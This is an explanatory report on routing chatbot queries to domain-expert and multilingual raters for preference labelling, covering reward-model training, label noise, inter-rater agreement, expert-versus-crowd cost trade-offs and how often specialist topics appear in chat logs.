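# Routing Chatbot Queries to Expert and Multilingual Annotators

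## What it means to send chatbot questions to specialist raters

Companies that build chatbots pay people, called raters, annotators or labellers, to read the chatbots' answers and say which are better. Developers use these judgments to train models and to check whether a new model is better than an old one. Many raters are generalists, meaning that the company did not require training in the subject of the query when it hired them. But users ask about drug doses, leases, faulty code and mathematics, in dozens of languages, and a generalist may be unable to tell a right answer to such questions from a wrong one.

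Routing is meant to address this problem. The developer sorts real queries into clusters that are similar in topic, task or language, and sends each cluster to raters with suitable qualifications. A domain expert, or specialist, is a rater with a verified degree, licence, work experience or language skill.

### From a label to a chatbot

A rater sees a query with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one, usually on a graded scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, used six grades from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and a seventh option for "neither response is valid". The rater's choice is called a preference label. It only compares the two answers, and both may be wrong, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook.

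Developers then train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a numerical score, on many thousands of these labels. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to labels by a formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. In the last stage, the chatbot answers more queries, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labels.

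Suppose now that raters mislabel some item with probability ρ. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, show that the expected training loss (the penalty that training tries to make small) splits in two:

(1 − ρ) × (loss against the true label) + ρ × (loss against the wrong label)

When raters mislabel an item at a rate of ρ = 0.1, most labels are correct, and the reward model learns roughly the right preference but with less confidence. Once ρ exceeds one half, training favors the wrong answer, and more labels from the same raters only increase the reward model's confidence in it. A low average error rate doesn't prevent this, because ρ varies by item. Raters who are right on 90% of all queries could still be wrong on most dosing questions where the false answer is better written.

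Random labelling errors do limited harm to a reward model. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers replaced part of the training labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, where guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.804 with a quarter of them randomised and 0.757 with half. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer, such as longer ones, do not cancel out in this way. Wang and colleagues took a reward model trained on their English labels and tested it on pairs in which one answer contained a planted error. It preferred the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both were short, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer.

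In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how label errors affect a chatbot's safety. They treated the labels of a public safety dataset as true and flipped some of them, with a probability that varied by item. They trained one reward model directly on the corrupted labels and another with a correction that drew on a small clean sample, 5% of the data. On HarmBench, a test of how a model handles harmful requests, a small chatbot trained against the uncorrected reward model scored 0.665 for safety, and the same chatbot trained against the corrected one scored 0.794. The damage from the flipped labels persisted through the training of both the reward model and the chatbot, though the errors were simulated and real raters' mistakes may follow a different pattern.

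A developer who looks only at averages can miss disagreements between crowd workers and experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two groups' labels on the same answers. Both sets of labels produced the same ranking of six chatbots, but the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the items where each group was unanimous. Because a reward model trains on single items, Jha conjectures that the choice of raters matters more for training one than for ranking chatbots, but has not tested this.

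### The routing pipeline

The first step is to collect queries, which a company can sample from its own logs. Wang and colleagues used two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat-1M and ShareGPT, sampling one for a range of topics and difficulty and the other for a range of languages. They also filtered out unsafe material and personal data.

The next step is to group the queries. Software can sort similar ones into hundreds of narrow clusters, but HelpSteer3-Preference has just four broad groups: general, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), code and multilingual.

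Someone must then decide what qualifications raters need for each group. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for STEM, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for the multilingual group. Such requirements guarantee less when a group is broad, since a pool of science graduates includes many people who could not follow a proof in analysis.

Raters usually come through outside vendors. Two of them, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions for HelpSteer3-Preference. A credential doesn't guarantee good ratings, so vendors also test candidates. For the original HelpSteer dataset of 2023, candidates had to complete a course and pass trial assignments before joining. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share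 of those early batches.

Routing happens at assignment, when a rule sends each query and its two answers to a pool of raters. The rule can misroute a query, so under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, raters in the general pool flag and skip any task that needs real coding ability or is in a language their pool doesn't cover.

Several people label each item, and the developer has to combine their labels. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per item and kept the three that agreed best. They dropped the item if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. If four raters give −2, −2, −1 and +3, where negative numbers favour answer A, this procedure discards the +3, and the average of the others rounds to −2, "A is better". But if the +3 came from the one rater who noticed a dangerous dose in answer A, the only correct label is lost. This filtering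 works well when most of the raters are competent to judge the item, which routing tries to ensure.

The last step is an audit, in which trusted experts re-rate a sample of the finished labels. This catches bad raters and badly drawn clusters, and the sample can also serve as the small clean set needed for a correction like the one in *CleanRM*.

### Five sample queries

The queries below are invented, but each stands for a common kind.

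| Query | What a generalist can judge | What a generalist cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dosing: an adult with weak kidneys asks whether the usual dose of gabapentin, a medicine for nerve pain, is safe | Whether the answer is clear and calm, and suggests asking a pharmacist | Whether the dose suits that level of kidney function |
| Tenancy dispute: a tenant asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit to repaint after three years | Whether the answer is polite and well organised, and asks where the tenant lives | Whether the rule it cites exists, applies there and covers repainting |
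| Concurrency bug: a programmer asks why two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) sometimes leave a shared counter too low | Whether the explanation reads well and the code is tidy | Whether the fix removes the fault or only makes it rarer |
| Proof step: a student asks why a proof may swap a limit and an integral | Whether the answer deals with the step in question and explains its symbols | Whether the condition it states is strong enough to allow the swap |
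| Malaria in Hausa: a mother asks, in Hausa, whether her child can stop the malaria tablets now that the fever has gone | Without Hausa, length and layout; with Hausa, also fluency and tone | The medical advice and, without Hausa, nearly everything else |

A rater can fall short on these queries for different reasons. On the proof step, a rater might lack subject knowledge. One answer might be that the swap is always allowed when the functions are continuous, which is false. Another might be that it is allowed if they converge uniformly on a bounded interval, which is true. Both answers sound equally authoritative to a rater who doesn't know the mathematics.

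A rater given the malaria question may lack the language skills, the medical knowledge or both. A doctor who speaks English but not Hausa can judge the advice only through a translation, which hides any fault in the Hausa. A Hausa speaker with no medical training can judge the language but not the medical advice. The developer must find one person with both skills or combine the work of two.

In the tenancy dispute, by contrast, the rater lacks time or tools. A careful generalist with an afternoon and access to the statutes might well settle it, while a lawyer with five minutes might not. The concurrency bug is partly the same kind of problem, because the fault appears only occasionally and even an experienced engineer may need to run the code many times. Wang and colleagues let raters search the web but banned AI tools. Routing supplies knowledge and language, but it doesn't give an expert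 more time.

Under the HelpSteer3-Preference rules, the concurrency bug would go to the code pool and the proof step to the STEM pool. Raters would skip the dosing question, the tenancy dispute and the malaria question, because the guidelines exclude all requests for medical or legal advice. The malaria question is also in Hausa, which is not among the dataset's 13 natural languages. The queries on which a bad answer could hurt the user most would therefore get no label.

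### Mislabels and differences of preference

Two raters may disagree because one of them is wrong or because they have different preferences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misread instruction, and distinguishes it from legitimate variation in human judgment. A generalist who picks the wrong gabapentin dose does not fit this definition well, because they may have read everything carefully. For routing, it is more useful to define a mislabel as any case where there is a right answer and the rater missed it, whatever the cause.

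*CleanRM* gives one example of a labelling error and one of a difference in preference. In the first, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM, and one of the two replies changes the time to 2 PM. An annotator who prefers that reply has mislabelled the pair. In the second, one reply offers practical help and the other offers comfort, and reasonable people will choose differently.

Preference accounts for much of the disagreement in general-purpose data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers, and found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, level of complexity or a vague query. Factual errors or other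 defects in the answers were involved in 14% and 24% of disagreements in the two datasets.

Those last two figures cover the disagreements where a specialist could help most, but they leave out a worse case, in which every rater misses the same error and there is no disagreement to count. Software that looks for suspect labels does not solve this problem either. Pan and colleagues ran one such program, Cleanlab, on five public datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels. A flagged label may be a mistake, or it may reflect a rater's unusual taste.

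Specialists' ratings can also reflect personal taste. Two correct answers about gabapentin may differ in how much pharmacology they explain, and a pharmacist may favour the more detailed one when the patient would prefer the simpler one. Being licensed doesn't give the pharmacist special authority over how much detail is best.

### Measuring agreement: kappa and alpha

Raw agreement flatters raters, because two people who guess will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Say two raters each judge 100 pairs. Both choose A on 60 pairs and both choose B on 20, so they agree on 80%. On the other 20 pairs they split evenly, which means that each rater chose A 70 times in all. Two people who picked at random in those proportions would both say A on 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and both say B on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so chance alone gives 58%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most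 there could be:

(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had chosen A on half the pairs, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. On graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the example, it is 0.53. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits projects where each rater sees only a fraction of the items.

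Researchers commonly call agreement values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses these conventional labels, calls them arbitrary. It matters more whether researchers calculated agreement before or after removing disagreements. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference after removing outlying labels and contested items, while Zhang and colleagues, who kept the disagreements in, report 0.27 and 0.39 for their two datasets. Neither statistic measures correctness, because two generalists who both accept a fluent answer with the wrong dose agree perfectly.

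### The kinds of evidence

Whether routing is worthwhile depends on several quantities, and no single kind of study supplies them all. Researchers can calculate from theory how much more accurate an expert must be before one expert label beats several cheaper ones, but they have to take the accuracies as given. They can estimate those accuracies with side-by-side tests, in which generalists and experts rate the same answers, if they have an independent standard of correctness. Without one, a test shows only that the groups differ. Researchers can use chat logs to measure how common specialist questions are among real users. Studies of low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few available raters, cover the case in which there is hardly anyone to route questions to.

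Studies of agreement among experts limit how much anyone should trust a single expert's label. Training experiments are the most relevant to developers because they compare models trained on different labels. They can also test whether a language model could do the rating instead. Market data and company reports cover the price and supply of experts.

Little evidence is available from inside the leading companies. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found that, after 2022, the makers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting who their raters were or how they trained them. According to Lambert, outsiders also do not know what mix of human and AI labels goes into the latest models. Much of what follows therefore rests on public datasets, whose raters and rules may differ from those the companies use.

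## Theory: when an expert's label is worth more than several cheaper ones

A developer who needs a label for one query can buy it from a generalist or pay more for a domain expert. The expert is the better buy when

(expert's accuracy − generalist's accuracy) × value of a correct label > expert's price − generalist's price

Accuracy is the probability that a rater picks the better answer on the specific kind of query being labeled. The value of a correct label is how much better off the developer is with it than with a wrong one. This value is high for a drug-dosing query, where a chatbot trained on the wrong label might hurt someone, and low where the developer already has thousands of good labels on similar queries. The price should cover everything the developer spends to get one usable label, including screening raters and throwing out bad work.

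Suppose a generalist is right 60% of the time and charges 1 unit per label, while an expert is right 85% of the time and charges 10. The expert raises accuracy by 25 percentage points and the price by 9 units, so hiring the expert is worthwhile if a correct label is worth more than 36 units (9 / 0.25). Developers will rarely know that value precisely, but the rule still settles the clear cases. If both raters would be right 95% of the time, the expert isn't worth the higher price, however valuable a correct label is.

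### Buying several generalist votes

The developer could also buy several generalist labels and take the majority. If five raters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

Four extra votes therefore add only eight percentage points. Matching the 85% expert takes 27 of these raters, since 25 of them get to 84.6%. The number depends heavily on how good each generalist is:

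| Accuracy of each generalist | Accuracy of a majority of five | Smallest odd panel that matches one 85% expert |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 41% | None |
| 55% | 59% | 107 |
| 60% | 68% | 27 |
| 65% | 76% | 11 |
| 70% | 84% | 7 |

At the prices in the example, five votes are never the best purchase. Going from one vote to five costs 4 more units, which is worthwhile only if a correct label is worth more than about 48. But the expert is a better purchase than a single generalist when a correct label is worth more than 36, and better than the panel of five when it is worth more than 30. With these accuracies, a panel is the best purchase for some queries only if the expert charges more than about 11 times the generalist's price.

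Majority voting lowers accuracy when each rater is right less than half the time. This can happen with generalists when the wrong answer is the more convincing one, as with the false claim that continuity is enough to swap a limit and an integral. If each rater is right 45% of the time on such a query, a majority vote of five is right 41% of the time, and a majority vote of 27 only 30%.

### When raters make the same mistakes

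The assumption most likely to fail is that errors are independent, because generalists share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose three quarters of the queries in a cluster are ordinary and the other quarter contain a convincing error. Each generalist is right on 65% of the ordinary queries and 45% of the others. The average is still 60%, but no panel reaches 85%. Accuracy peaks at about 80% with around 50 raters, then falls towards 75% because a very large panel gets every ordinary query right but none of the others.

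*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result. As a panel grows, the probability that its majority is wrong approaches the probability of meeting a query on which its members do worse than chance. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent votes a panel of n raters is worth, when γ is the correlation between their votes:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

At γ = 0.1, five raters are worth 3.6 independent votes, and a thousand are worth about ten. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of language-model judges.

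The formula can still overestimate how useful a panel is. In the example with deceptive queries, a correlation of only about 0.03 limits the panel to 32 effective votes. Thirty-two independent raters would beat the expert, yet the panel never does. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Kaniovski pointed out in 2010 that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, shows that a majority can be wrong more often than its average member, though never more than twice as often. If generalists are wrong 40% of the time, their majority could therefore be wrong up to 80% of the time.

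A developer can use items with known answers to measure how much accuracy a majority vote loses when annotators' errors are correlated. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of people diagnosing cancer from scans, put participants into every possible group of three and recorded how often the majority diagnosis was correct. It then calculated how often each group would have been correct if its members' errors were independent, and called the difference between the two figures the dependence penalty. A developer could run the same calculation on a few hundred expert-checked queries to find out whether a generalist pool's votes are worth combining.

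Staged voting saves money, but it depends even more on annotators making independent errors. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) analyses a scheme in which a third person votes only if the first two disagree. Suppose the first two are generalists who are each right 60% of the time, and the third is the expert, who is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the generalists agree on the right answer 36% of the time and disagree 48% of the time, so the final label is right 77% of the time (0.36 + 0.48 × 0.85). The average cost is 6.8 units, compared with 10 for sending everything to the expert.

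Now suppose that half the time the second generalist makes the same choice as the first, right or wrong. Agreement rises from 52% to 76% of queries, which could be mistaken for better quality, but the accuracy of the final label drops to 68%. This is because the two generalists now agree on the wrong answer for 28% of queries, and the expert never sees those.

### Estimating who is reliable

The decision rule also assumes that the developer knows each rater's accuracy. If two in five people in the expert pool are no more accurate than generalists despite their credentials, the pool's average accuracy is 75%, and a correct label must be worth 60 units, not 36, to justify the expert price.

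Dawid and Skene's method, published in 1979, estimates each rater's accuracy from the labels alone. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It then compares each rater's labels with that guess to build a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true answer. Next it recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to raters whose tables show higher accuracy, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

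When independent raters choose between two answers, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). A generalist who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and an expert who is right 85% of the time gets 1.73. The expert should therefore outvote four generalists who all disagree, but not five.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared ways of combining labels from twelve simulated annotators: five expert, five mediocre and two adversarial. In one version, annotators missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%. Giving each annotator a single weight did no better than majority voting, because one weight cannot represent two different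 error rates. In another version, which had no adversarial annotators and no asymmetry between misses and false alarms, Dawid–Skene's gain over majority voting shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 points.

For preference labels, "A" and "B" are arbitrary names, so a developer who wants this benefit must first recode the choices as meaningful categories, such as "longer answer" and "shorter answer". The method could then detect a rater's bias towards length.

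Dawid–Skene cannot detect an error that most raters share. When four generalists keep accepting the same false claim and one expert keeps rejecting it, the method rates the claim as probably true and lowers its estimate of the expert's accuracy. Correcting this requires an outside standard, usually a set of questions whose answers the developer already knows.

The method also uses the same table for a rater across all subjects. *DOCS* (Zheng, Li and Cheng, 2016) addresses that problem with a system that assigns questions to online crowd workers by domain. It finds the names in a question, looks them up in a knowledge base and calculates how strongly the question belongs to each of 26 domains. It also records each worker's accuracy separately for each domain.

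In the worked example from DOCS, three workers answer whether Michael Jordan won more NBA championships than Kobe Bryant. The system rates the question as 78% sports and 22% films, since Jordan also starred in a film. One worker, whose accuracy in sports is 0.9, answers yes. The other two, with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.3, answer no. DOCS gives "yes", the correct answer, a probability of 0.79. This is partly because the worker with 0.3 accuracy is usually wrong about sports, so that worker's "no" is evidence for "yes".

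New workers first answer 20 test questions with known answers, which DOCS spreads across domains in proportion to the real workload. In the experiments, accuracy rose with the number of test questions up to about 20 and then levelled off. When a worker asks for more work, DOCS estimates how much that worker's answer would reduce the uncertainty of each available question, and assigns the questions with the largest expected reduction. A sports expert therefore gets sports questions whose answers are still uncertain, rather than ones where one answer is already 99% likely.

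Zheng and colleagues' method, DOCS, recovered more correct answers than majority voting or Dawid–Skene on four sets of 328 to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten workers per question. The questions covered topics such as basketball, cars and the calories in food. A question about a named player is easy to place in a domain and its answer is easy to check, but neither is true of many chatbot queries. DOCS also assumes, as Dawid–Skene does, that workers err independently.

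### The expertise problem

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, brought the same idea to RLHF. They call raters "teachers" and start from a standard model of noisy choice, the Boltzmann model:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

The scores measure the true quality of the answers, and β measures the rater's reliability. A rater with β = 0 guesses, and one with a very large β almost always picks the better answer. If two answers are one point apart, a generalist who picks the better one 60% of the time has a β of 0.41, and an expert who does so 85% of the time has a β of 1.73. Fixing β at 1 for everyone gives the Bradley–Terry formula, so the usual method treats all raters as equally reliable.

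Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β depend on the pair being compared. Each rater's β is highest at a centre of expertise and declines with distance from it. The training algorithm cannot observe β. The expertise problem is to choose raters and queries so that the final system does as well as possible on the true scores.

They tested this on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The four teachers were programs that knew the true scores and made errors at a rate set by β. A learning algorithm called PEBBLE showed the teachers pairs of short movement clips and trained on their choices. The researchers compared picking a teacher at random with picking the one with the highest β for each pair.

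| Method | Cartpole: mean reward ± standard deviation | Walker: mean reward ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable teacher | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The walker result is large and clear. The cartpole result is much weaker evidence, because the gain is about as big as the spread between runs and each figure averages only five runs. Both results also show the most that routing could achieve in this setup, because the researchers gave the selection rule the true β values, which they acknowledge no developer has for real people.

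In these experiments β is never negative, so the worst a teacher can do is guess. This leaves out the case that should worry a developer most, a generalist who is right only 45% of the time because the wrong answer is more convincing. If anything, the omission makes the experiments understate the harm of sending queries to the wrong people.

### Queries outside every rater's domain

Some pairs fall so far from every teacher's centre of expertise that even the best available teacher is unreliable. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call these inter-domain queries. Picking the teacher with the highest β does not help much with them. They tried to avoid such queries by choosing pairs of similar clips, which are more likely to fall within one teacher's domain.

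This raised the walker's reward from 890 to 950 but lowered the cartpole's from 756 to 580, possibly because the algorithm learns little from very similar clips. A hybrid rule, which also favoured pairs on which the reward models' predictions differed, scored 939 on the walker and 794 on the cartpole. Given the spread between runs, these results support only the general conclusion that an easily judged pair may not be worth labelling.

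A chatbot developer has less freedom, because users decide what to ask. Some queries, like the malaria question in Hausa, may fall outside every available rater's domain. The developer can either train without these hard cases or split the work.

*Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (Gandhi and Strubell, 2026) proposes dividing an annotation task into parts and giving each part to the cheapest annotator who can do it adequately, so that experts work only on the parts that need them. For the malaria query, a Hausa speaker could judge the language and translate the medical claims for a doctor to check. Gandhi and Strubell worked on marking up entities and relations in documents, where the parts separate more easily. In a chatbot's answer, the parts interact. For example, a dose may be correct in the translation but ambiguous in the Hausa. Someone also has to decide how to weigh good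 advice in poor Hausa against worse advice in good Hausa, and neither rater is qualified to do that alone.

### Choosing the query and the rater together

A less reliable rater can be more informative than the most reliable one, even when price doesn't matter. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) explains why. A perfect rater always chooses the better answer, even if it is only slightly better, so the developer never learns how large the gap in quality is. A less reliable rater sometimes chooses the worse answer, and the frequency of those errors reveals the size of the gap.

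In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) built this into a procedure for choosing queries and raters together. Each rater has a separate β for each category of query. (They describe Daniels-Koch and Freedman's β as fixed for each rater, but theirs already varied with the query.) The reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, called features, and scores it with their weighted sum. The procedure is designed to learn the weights from as few labels as possible.

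After some labels have come in, the weights are still uncertain, and the plausible values form a cloud shaped like an ellipsoid. A D-optimal design chooses the next label so as to shrink the volume of that ellipsoid as much as possible. Formally, the procedure picks the query and rater that maximise

det[ H + β² p(1 − p) zzᵀ ]

H is a matrix that adds up the information from all labels so far, and its determinant (det) grows as the ellipsoid shrinks. The vector z is the difference between the two answers' features, and p is the predicted probability that this rater prefers A. A standard identity reduces the choice to maximising one number:

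β² p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z

The right-hand factor is large when the two answers differ in ways that earlier labels provide little information about. The left-hand factor is the rater's contribution. The procedure collects the chosen label, re-estimates the weights and repeats until its label budget runs out.

The left-hand factor contains the trade-off that Barnett and colleagues describe. When two answers are one point apart, the 85% expert (β = 1.73) provides nearly ten times as much information as the 60% generalist (β = 0.41). When they are four points apart, the expert is right 99.9% of the time, so the expert's label is almost certain in advance, and the generalist provides nearly eight times as much information. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the most reliable rater is not always the most informative.

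The paper concludes that a developer should not rely only on lawyers for legal questions, since people from other fields can offer valuable insights. The theorem doesn't fully support this conclusion. It concerns noise, in a model where everyone is aiming at the same scores and the developer knows how noisy each person is. It does support sending pairs where one response is clearly better to generalists and close pairs to experts, which also saves money.

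In a simulation with 20 raters, five categories and 1,000 labels, choosing which queries to label reduced error more than choosing who labelled them. The average error in the weights was 3.30 when the procedure chose both the query and the rater at random, 2.16 when it selected only the rater, 1.48 when it selected only the query and 1.25 when it selected both.

The gains on real labels were smaller. Liu and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot answers, which gave them 42,306 comparisons from 14 groups of annotators on 22 topics. They trained reward models on 5,000 labels each and used the models to pick the best of two to four answers. Answers picked with the full method had an average human score of 69.7, against 68.7 for random selection. When the procedure chose labels in batches of 100 instead of 50, the difference fell to half a point.

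The method needs an estimate of every β. Liu and colleagues checked its robustness by adding random errors to the values in simulation, and performance remained stable. But all the errors were upward, so the test did not cover a mix of overrating some people and underrating others, which could happen if a developer trusts credentials too much.

### Dividing a budget

The D-optimal rule accounts for the number of labels but not their cost. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) adds prices to a related problem, ranking chatbots as precisely as possible on a fixed budget. Its optimal policy gives each comparison a probability of being labeled, which falls as the label's price rises.

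In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) assign every rater a reliability (β) and a price. At each step, their algorithm either acts on what it has learned so far or pays a rater for another comparison. One experiment replaced the raters with Covid tests: a symptom survey at $1.20 (β = 0.36), an antigen test at $42 (β = 1.32) and a PCR test at $62 (β = 2.54). The task was to find the better of two vaccines while keeping infections and testing costs down.

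The selection algorithm found the better vaccine with few tests. Methods that tested on a fixed schedule also found it, but they ran more tests than necessary. A method that never tested earned slightly more than the algorithm during the trial but did not identify the better vaccine. A developer who buys the cheapest labels and never checks them against an expert's is doing the equivalent of never testing. This saves money, but it leaves the developer without a reliable way to tell whether the chatbot's advice is right.

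Freedman and colleagues also estimate β by giving all raters the same pair and comparing the log-odds of their choices, which worked well in simulation. But a person who sees the same pair twenty times will mostly repeat the first answer, so in practice a developer would need many pairs of similar difficulty. The selection algorithm handles only small problems, with a few items and a short list of possible scores.

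In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how to split a budget between expensive true labels and cheap judgments about which of two AI outputs is closer to the truth. They prove that without some true labels, the estimate can settle on a wrong value however many cheap judgments the developer buys. Cheap judgments are worth adding only if they carry enough information for their price. The theory is about estimating statistical quantities, such as the relation between hedging and politeness in online requests, and does not directly cover reward models. Expert labels are also not perfectly true, since experts often contradict one another. Still, the result is a good argument against spending the whole budget on generalists when queries need specialist knowledge.

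Whoever does the rating, the developer must choose between collecting more labels per query and labelling more queries. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examined this choice on three collections of dialogue in which several people had labelled the emotions. A second additional label on an item improved predictions of the panel's votes only 32% to 38% as much as the first. In all 15 budget comparisons, spreading a fixed budget across more items beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The paper recommends spreading the budget only for projects that want broad coverage. This approach probably suits generalists on easy queries and experts on hard ones. It does not suit generalists on deceptive queries, where it produces more wrong labels.

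### Queries with no single right answer

All of this theory assumes that raters are trying to report the same thing. Freedman and colleagues explicitly assume that raters share one set of true scores and differ only in how well they perceive them. This assumption is false wherever raters disagree because their preferences differ, which is common in general chatbot data.

As a result, reliability estimates start to measure conformity. Liu and colleagues estimated each PRISM group's β from how well its choices fitted a single set of weights. A group with unusual but consistent tastes would get a low β in some categories, just like a group that was guessing, so the selection rule would often skip it. Freedman and colleagues similarly warn that biased estimates could exclude people by education, seniority or cultural background.

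Majority voting causes a different distortion by exaggerating how many users share the majority's preference. Suppose that 60% of users prefer a short answer about gabapentin and 40% prefer a longer one, and both answers are correct. The 60% then describes users' preferences rather than accuracy. A reward model trained on single votes from a fair sample of users would score the short answer 0.41 points higher, which reproduces the 60–40 split. If the developer instead labels each such pair by the majority of 27 votes, the model will score the short answer about 1.8 points higher, as though 86% of users preferred it. On such matters of taste, the cheaper rater is the better choice under the decision rule at any price difference.

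## Chat logs: how many questions need a specialist, and how they are found

A developer that knows what kinds of queries are worth paying an expert to label still has to learn how common they are and find them among millions of others. Logs of real conversations give a fair idea of what people ask about, but a much poorer idea of which answers a generalist could not judge.

### Health, code, mathematics and law

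More than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), and one in four regular users asks about it in a given week. Nearly 2 million of these messages a week concern health insurance, and someone who knows how insurers handle claims may be a better judge of those than a doctor.

Conversations that users gave to researchers suggest a similar or higher share. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in four countries. Health made up 5.4% of conversations in Pakistan, 6.7% in Nigeria, 7.1% in India and 11.6% in Brazil. In InVivoGPT, another collection of ChatGPT conversations, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) puts health at 10.1% and mental health at a further 5.7%. The definitions differ (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella include fitness coaching, for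 instance), so these figures support only a rough range of 5% to 12%.

The mix of topics also depends on the device. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Health was the leading topic on phones at all hours (GeekWire, 2025), while desktop users asked mostly about work and technical matters during office hours.

Estimates for programming vary far more. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the main source for ChatGPT, uses a model to classify about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares Bing Copilot with the WildChat collection, whose users agreed to make their conversations public. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) sorts LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from a free online service that about 210,000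 people used in 2023. LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, published its own breakdown in *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*.

| Log | Share about programming or software | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer accounts | 4.2% of messages | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Bing Copilot | 5.1% of conversations among the least active users, 8.9% among the most active | *Adopt ≠ Adapt* |
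| WildChat | 13% to 16% of conversations, depending on how active the user is | *Adopt ≠ Adapt* |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 18% of English conversations, after removal of duplicates | Schneider and colleagues |
| LMArena | About 28% of prompts | LMArena |
| Claude | 33% of work-related conversations | Chatterji and colleagues, citing Anthropic |

Some of this spread comes from what each source counts, since the Claude figure excludes everything unrelated to work. Much of it probably comes from differences in users, since the open datasets came from people who sought out a new model to try. A developer that used those datasets to decide how many programmers to hire could hire three or four times as many as ChatGPT's consumer traffic requires.

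The ChatGPT figure has a different weakness. Technical help, which covers programming, calculation and data analysis, fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers moved to coding tools that connect to the models directly. Those users still need good code, but their queries no longer appear in the chat log.

Mathematical calculation accounts for another 3% of ChatGPT messages. Tutoring and teaching account for 10.2%, and some of that is also mathematics. There is no comparable figure for law because OpenAI's list has no legal category. LMArena has a law and government category, which is large enough to support its own ranking of models.

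### Languages, and the users whom the logs miss

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported in June that over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these languages. LMArena, also called Arena, reports that its prompts come in more than 100 languages and that slightly more than half are in English. English is much more common in the older open data, accounting for 777,000 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

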